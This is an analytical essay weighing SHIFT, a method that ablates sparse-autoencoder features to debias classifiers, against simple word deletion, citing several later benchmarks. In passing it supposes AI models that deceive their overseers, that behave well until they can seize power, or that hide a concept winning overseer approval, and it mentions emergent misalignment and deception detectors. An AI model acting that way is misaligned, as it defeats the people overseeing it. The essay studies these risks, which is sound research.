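Word deletion at layer 1 matches SHIFT at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues ran their experiment. At layer 4, deletion reaches only 86.5 percent accuracy, while SHIFT with retraining, again the fairer comparison, reaches 93.1 percent. Hua gives no worst-group accuracy for deletion at layer 4 and no result for SHIFT at layer 1.

Hua also doesn't explain in the post why layer 1 was chosen. Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 for its accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies, and they never tuned SHIFT on the balanced set because the problem doesn't allow it. If Hua tried several layers and kept the one that did best on the balanced set, the baseline was tuned on data that SHIFT couldn't use. An early layer could still be a legitimate choice. Someone who wants a classifier to rely on words could reasonably pick a layer where the model has done little further processing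 of them. The original selection rule might also pick a different layer on the edited text, where pronouns no longer reveal the answer. Without such a justification, the fairest reading is that deletion can equal SHIFT's score but has not done so under the same restrictions.

The argument about the dataset doesn't depend on a tie. At layer 4, deleting some pronouns and titles closes 79 percent of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle (24.6 of 31.1 points). Ablating the 10 embedding features closes about as much, as one would expect if the two operations do nearly the same thing.

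It is unclear why deletion does worse at layer 4 than at layer 1. By layer 4, Pythia may have inferred the person's gender from the remaining clues, such as names and "mother", and carried that information to other tokens. If so, ablating features in later layers could remove gender information that deletion leaves behind. Hua did not test this, but it is the most plausible way for SHIFT to have a real advantage on this dataset.

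Unlike SHIFT, deleting gendered words also requires someone to suspect beforehand that gender is the problem and to know which words express it. On these biographies, however, a researcher could probably notice the problem with less work. A classifier trained on averaged embeddings gives every word a weight, so the researcher could sort the vocabulary by weight. If "she" and "her" came out near the top, the researcher would know what to delete without having trained an SAE or read 67 features.

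The case is weakest for Gemma-2-2B. Hua did not run word deletion on it, and the embedding result can't carry over because Marks and colleagues used no embedding SAE for that model. The available ones were experimental and had only 4,000 features. SHIFT with retraining still nearly matched the oracle on Gemma, using only features from inside the layers. Those features may also be word detectors, but we can't infer that from the Pythia ablations.

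The Gemma test has a different weakness, because the size of the bias depends heavily on how the classifier is trained. At the strongly biased layer that Marks and colleagues picked, the original classifier matched gender 81.9 percent of the time and profession 67.7 percent. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own Gemma classifier on male professors and female nurses, and before any ablation it matched gender only 64 percent of the time and profession 86 percent. When they trained Gemma classifiers in large batches, accuracy on gender fell below 55 percent, close to chance. Other training settings might therefore have prevented some of the bias that SHIFT removed from Gemma, but a researcher without a balanced set could not have known which settings to choose.

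### Marks's reply

In a comment on Hua's post, Marks accepted the main criticism, that a method with the same resources as SHIFT can match its performance on this task. Marks and colleagues last revised their paper the same month, on 27 March 2025, and the conference version has no word-deletion baseline.

In the comment, Marks distinguishes whether an experiment like this shows that the method works as intended from whether it shows that the method beats simple alternatives. SHIFT could have failed to work as intended if the ablations had left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the same thing, but that did not happen, and Hua's results don't change this finding. Marks says the word-deletion result does refute the claim that SHIFT beats simple alternatives.

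Marks adds that people often underrate the second question. According to Marks, they might defend SHIFT by arguing that word deletion is a hack that happens to work on biographies but would fail on many other tasks where there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail. Marks finds the last part of that argument "a bit shaky". SHIFT may have worked here only because it was "essentially equivalent to simple gendered word deletion". If so, it could fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks considers SHIFT's ability to expose a correlation that nobody had noticed a smaller advantage.

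Marks considered the results without embedding features on Pythia and Gemma "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. That seems right, because although SHIFT can succeed without changing the embeddings, a feature in a later layer may still only detect a pronoun, and a method that removed only such features would score well on these biographies. Marks concluded that the only way to find out whether SHIFT works more generally was to compare it with word deletion on other tasks.

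## Where the two sides still differ and what later tests show

Marks and Hua agree about what happened with the biographies. They, like interpretability researchers generally, still disagree about what to expect on other tasks.

### Would SHIFT work where deleting words fails?

Most of the evidence comes from spurious correlation removal, an automated version of SHIFT that Karvonen and colleagues built in 2024 to compare SAEs. It starts with a classifier trained on data in which two labels always coincide. A program chooses features related to the unwanted label, sets them to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set, without retraining it. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

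score = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended label, A_ablated is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. By this formula, SHIFT would have scored 0.86 on Pythia-70M and 0.30 on Gemma-2-2B in the original experiment. Retraining brought both to about 1, so the automated score leaves out the step that accounted for most of the improvement on Gemma.

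The program also changes who picks the features. One version uses ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed only moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Later users of the score have generally picked features with a second classifier trained on the unwanted label, which is faster. This method can show that an SAE has separate features for two concepts, but not that a person without such labels would find them.

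Karvonen and colleagues also applied the score to Amazon reviews, which are labelled by product category (books or CDs, for example) and by whether the review is positive or negative. This looks like a better test than the biographies. English has few gendered pronouns, but people can express an opinion of a product in so many ways that nobody could list every word to delete. In a comment on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Marks suggested that the reviews might suit a comparison between SHIFT and word deletion. Karvonen and colleagues report that their main findings carried over to the reviews on Gemma-2-2B, but they compared SAEs only with one another, not with word deletion. They skipped Pythia-70M because its classifiers were poor at recognising product categories.

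On Gemma, even the biographies task was different, because the classifiers relied mainly on profession and so had little gender bias to remove. The researchers instead removed profession and measured how much accuracy on gender rose. The table shows percent accuracy on balanced data before and after the best ablation they found with any SAE.

| Model and professions | Gender: before | Gender: after | Profession: before | Profession: after |
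|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professors and nurses | 77 | 52 | 72 | 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architects and journalists | 86 | 53 | 63 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professors and nurses | 64 | 83 | 86 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architects and journalists | 69 | 94 | 80 | 55 |

In the Gemma rows, the ablation does the opposite of debiasing, since it leaves a classifier that sorts people largely by gender. A high score means that an SAE separates two concepts, regardless of which one a user would want to keep.

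Still, the reversed task is more relevant to Hua's objection than the original. Deleting a dozen pronouns and titles would not hide someone's profession, because many other words suggest nursing or academic work. On balanced data, the accuracies for gender and profession can total at most about 150 percent, because on half the biographies an answer can match only one of the two. For Gemma's professors and nurses, the total was 150 percent before the ablation and 148 percent after it. The classifier switched from one signal to the other with almost no general damage, which suggests that ablation can work on a concept that many words express. However, the features involved may each detect a single job word, and the figures are the best from many SAEs.

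Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the score one of eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For this score they focused on ablating 20 features, few enough to check by hand. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training requires small subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own, did best, despite doing slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. So SHIFT might work better with newer SAEs than with those from 2024. *SAEBench* also reports that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

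The scores on Gemma are much lower than the Pythia result might suggest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark five times on a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. Ablating 10 features recovered 17 percent of the lost accuracy on average, and ablating 500 recovered 35 percent. These results are roughly similar to SHIFT's 0.30 on Gemma before retraining, though the layer, data and choice of features differ.

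Chanin, who co-authored *SAEBench*, concludes that researchers should stop using the score to evaluate SAEs. When 500 features were ablated, scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. With 10 features ablated, scores fell for two of the four SAEs tested. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features to check how well each SAE had recovered them. When many features were ablated, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse. Scores also vary randomly, so two single runs with 10 features have to differ by about 0.03 to be distinguishable, on a score that averages 0.17.

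In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that the score rose during training on average, so the result evidently depends on the SAEs and the settings. Chanin's audit means that a high score is weak evidence of good features, so SHIFT's supporters can't rely on the benchmark to show that features are good. The audit doesn't show that ablation fails to debias classifiers. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still reports the score among its measures of SAEs.

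A more promising result comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) ablate an unwanted concept during fine-tuning so that the model learns the task without relying on that concept. They first tried this on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. Marks, a co-author, describes a harder test in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. With the ablation, the model still learned to write insecure code but was up to ten times less misaligned than a model trained on the same data without the ablation.

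Word deletion has no obvious counterpart in this experiment, because the training data is code and the unwanted lesson is not a word in it. The experiment is therefore the best available sign that ablating concepts can succeed where editing the text would fail. It uses a method related to SHIFT but does not test SHIFT itself, because the method changes what a language model learns, while SHIFT repairs a small classifier that takes its input from a fixed model.

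The applications that matter most for safety remain largely untried. In March 2025, Hua knew of nobody who had used SHIFT on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, to make it favour correct answers over flattering ones. Hua also proposed using SHIFT to improve a classifier that detects deception, in a setting where Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already built one. Apollo tried classifiers based on SAE features there, without the manual feature selection that SHIFT requires, and ordinary linear classifiers beat them. Apparently nobody has yet published the comparison Marks asked for between SHIFT and word deletion on a task other than the biographies.

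### Are the labels ever truly missing?

Even if SHIFT passed such a test, it would matter only where people can't get disambiguating labels. This issue came up in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team was giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority. In the comments, Marks argued that other researchers were looking for the value of interpretability in the wrong place. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of that value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and most of it to "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition".

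Marks therefore wasn't sure that SAEs were useful for discovering the gender bias. The experiment was impressive because, once people knew about the bias, they could remove it without labelled data that isolates gender. Marks maintained that word deletion did not undermine the conceptual argument for SHIFT.

Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of work, and someone willing to do it could presumably put the same effort into creating the missing data.

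How convincing this is depends on why the data is missing. In the example of X-rays from two hospitals, Marks says a fix might involve moving sick patients between hospitals at great expense. The obstacle there is cost, but training SAEs and reading their features also costs money. Even a small number of X-rays from the right hospitals might be enough, so the commenter seems to have the stronger argument here.

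Effort helps less when nobody can label the data. In one of Marks's hypothetical examples, a model reports what it thinks its overseer believes instead of what it believes itself. Researchers can easily write questions on which the two beliefs would differ, but they can't label the answers correctly if they share the overseer's mistake. In another, a model behaves well until it is certain that it has a real chance to seize power. Researchers can stage such a chance, but the model may notice. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve either problem, but Marks also doubts that people could recognise the relevant features in the first case.

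The biographies can't settle the matter, because the dataset already included male nurses and female professors, and the researchers held them back. Some of this is unavoidable, since researchers can only score a method with examples on which the intended and unintended signals differ, so any task with a clear score is one where somebody could get the labels. At most, researchers can imitate a shortage of labels honestly by not using them for any choice made before scoring.

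The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks later recommended that people outside research try to get better data before turning to interpretability, because that is often simpler. The remaining disagreement is about how often attempts to get better data will fail.

### What does a good simple baseline count against?

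Marks thinks researchers can draw two conclusions when a simple method matches an SAE. One is that the task was less impressive than it seemed, so the experiment is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability has fewer uses than people thought, which counts against the whole field.

Marks applies this to two cases besides the biographies. In the first, an "auditing game", teams tried to find out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model, and searching its training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Marks takes this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is needed less often. The second case is the finding that linear classifiers can also expose misleading correlations in a dataset. Marks regards this use of a classifier as arguably a form of interpretability, so the finding is mostly evidence for another interpretability method over SAEs.

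Word deletion doesn't use the model's internals, so by this reasoning its results should count against both SAEs and interpretability more broadly. The experiment provides less support for SAEs, and it is no longer one of the few cases where interpretability appeared to outperform ordinary methods.

Neel Nanda, whose team at DeepMind had announced the change of priorities, took a harsher view of SAEs in particular. In the exchange that Marks copied into the comments, Nanda said that several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed, and that researchers kept finding defects in the features, such as concepts with no feature of their own. The few successes seemed to him contrived or were limited to discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

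In their own experiment, Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect users asking a chatbot for something harmful. The training data were 4,046 prompts, and the classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks for bypassing the model's safeguards that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. The team expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to do better on the new prompts because they would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

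Instead, an ordinary linear classifier using the full activation did better on the new prompts. It was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one). A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear classifier on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs were also losing relevant information, since a linear classifier trained on their reconstruction of the activation scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original.

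Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a much wider range of tasks, in a study that led to a benchmark of 113 datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, classifiers built on a few SAE features rarely outperformed the alternatives, and did so only when many training labels were wrong or, possibly, when there was little data.

Marks objects that these experiments don't test what SHIFT does. In SHIFT, a person judges which features are relevant, whereas these experiments force a classifier to use few features and let an algorithm choose them. Marks expects that even a perfect SAE might not help such a classifier, so the classifier's failure is weak evidence against SAEs. Marks would accept an experiment in which people approve or reject features by hand as a fair test. Nanda replies that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, and that such a large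 gap suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts.

Marks is right about the design, but the DeepMind team did something close to SHIFT while preparing its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They had found an unintended signal by inspecting features, as SHIFT prescribes. They corrected the formatting differences in the data instead of ablating the feature. This also helped the ordinary classifier, which partly explains why it did so well.

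So the experiment supports using SAEs to find a problem, but the repair needed no SAE. Similarly, one could use SHIFT's feature list to discover the gender bias and then delete the pronouns. The team doubts that it would have noticed the question marks with linear classifiers alone, unless it had read through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such correlations without SAEs, by running a linear classifier over general text and looking at the passages where it responded most strongly. They also used a single SAE feature to find errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels.

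The two sides disagree partly because they hoped for different things from SAEs. Nanda's team was testing whether SAEs completely break a model's activity down into clear concepts. The results count heavily against that hope, as does the failed attempt to trace whole predictions in GPT-2-small. Marks never relied on that hope, and treats SAEs as a clustering tool loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. On this view, if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and partial understanding should already be useful. SHIFT was an attempt to show that, so the word-deletion result is more awkward for Marks's position than the DeepMind result.

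Other uses of SAEs have had mixed results. Nanda's list of failures includes unlearning, which means making a model lose dangerous knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) was one disappointing attempt. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes such failures to imprecise interventions with side effects, and reports significantly better results from intervening only when a classifier detects the dangerous subject in the input.

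In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how readable their features were with how well amplifying a feature steered the model's text towards a concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, that means the more readable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65 percent of the time. The correlation disappeared when the researchers used only the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions. Steering is not the same as debiasing a classifier, but the result is a reason not to assume that a feature is useful for controlling a concept because its label makes sense.

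### Does ablation remove a signal or only hide it?

Both sides have mostly assumed that ablating a concept's features removes the concept. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, casts doubt on this. The researchers ablated a single feature specific to French in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test did not change. They conclude that the ablation changed what the model tends to write without removing its knowledge.

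This matters less for SHIFT than it may seem, because the classifier only has to stop using gender information, which doesn't have to be removed from the language model. The retraining result suggests that the classifier did stop using it, even if the activations still contain it in some less accessible form.

The distinction matters if SHIFT is to work on reward models or on language models themselves, as its inventors hope. In a language model, many nonlinear layers follow the ablation, and some of them might reconstruct the missing concept from what is left, such as the SAE error term. A model might also stop expressing a concept but continue to reason with it, as Gemma continued to understand French. If the concept is winning the overseer's approval, this could make the problem harder to see without solving it.
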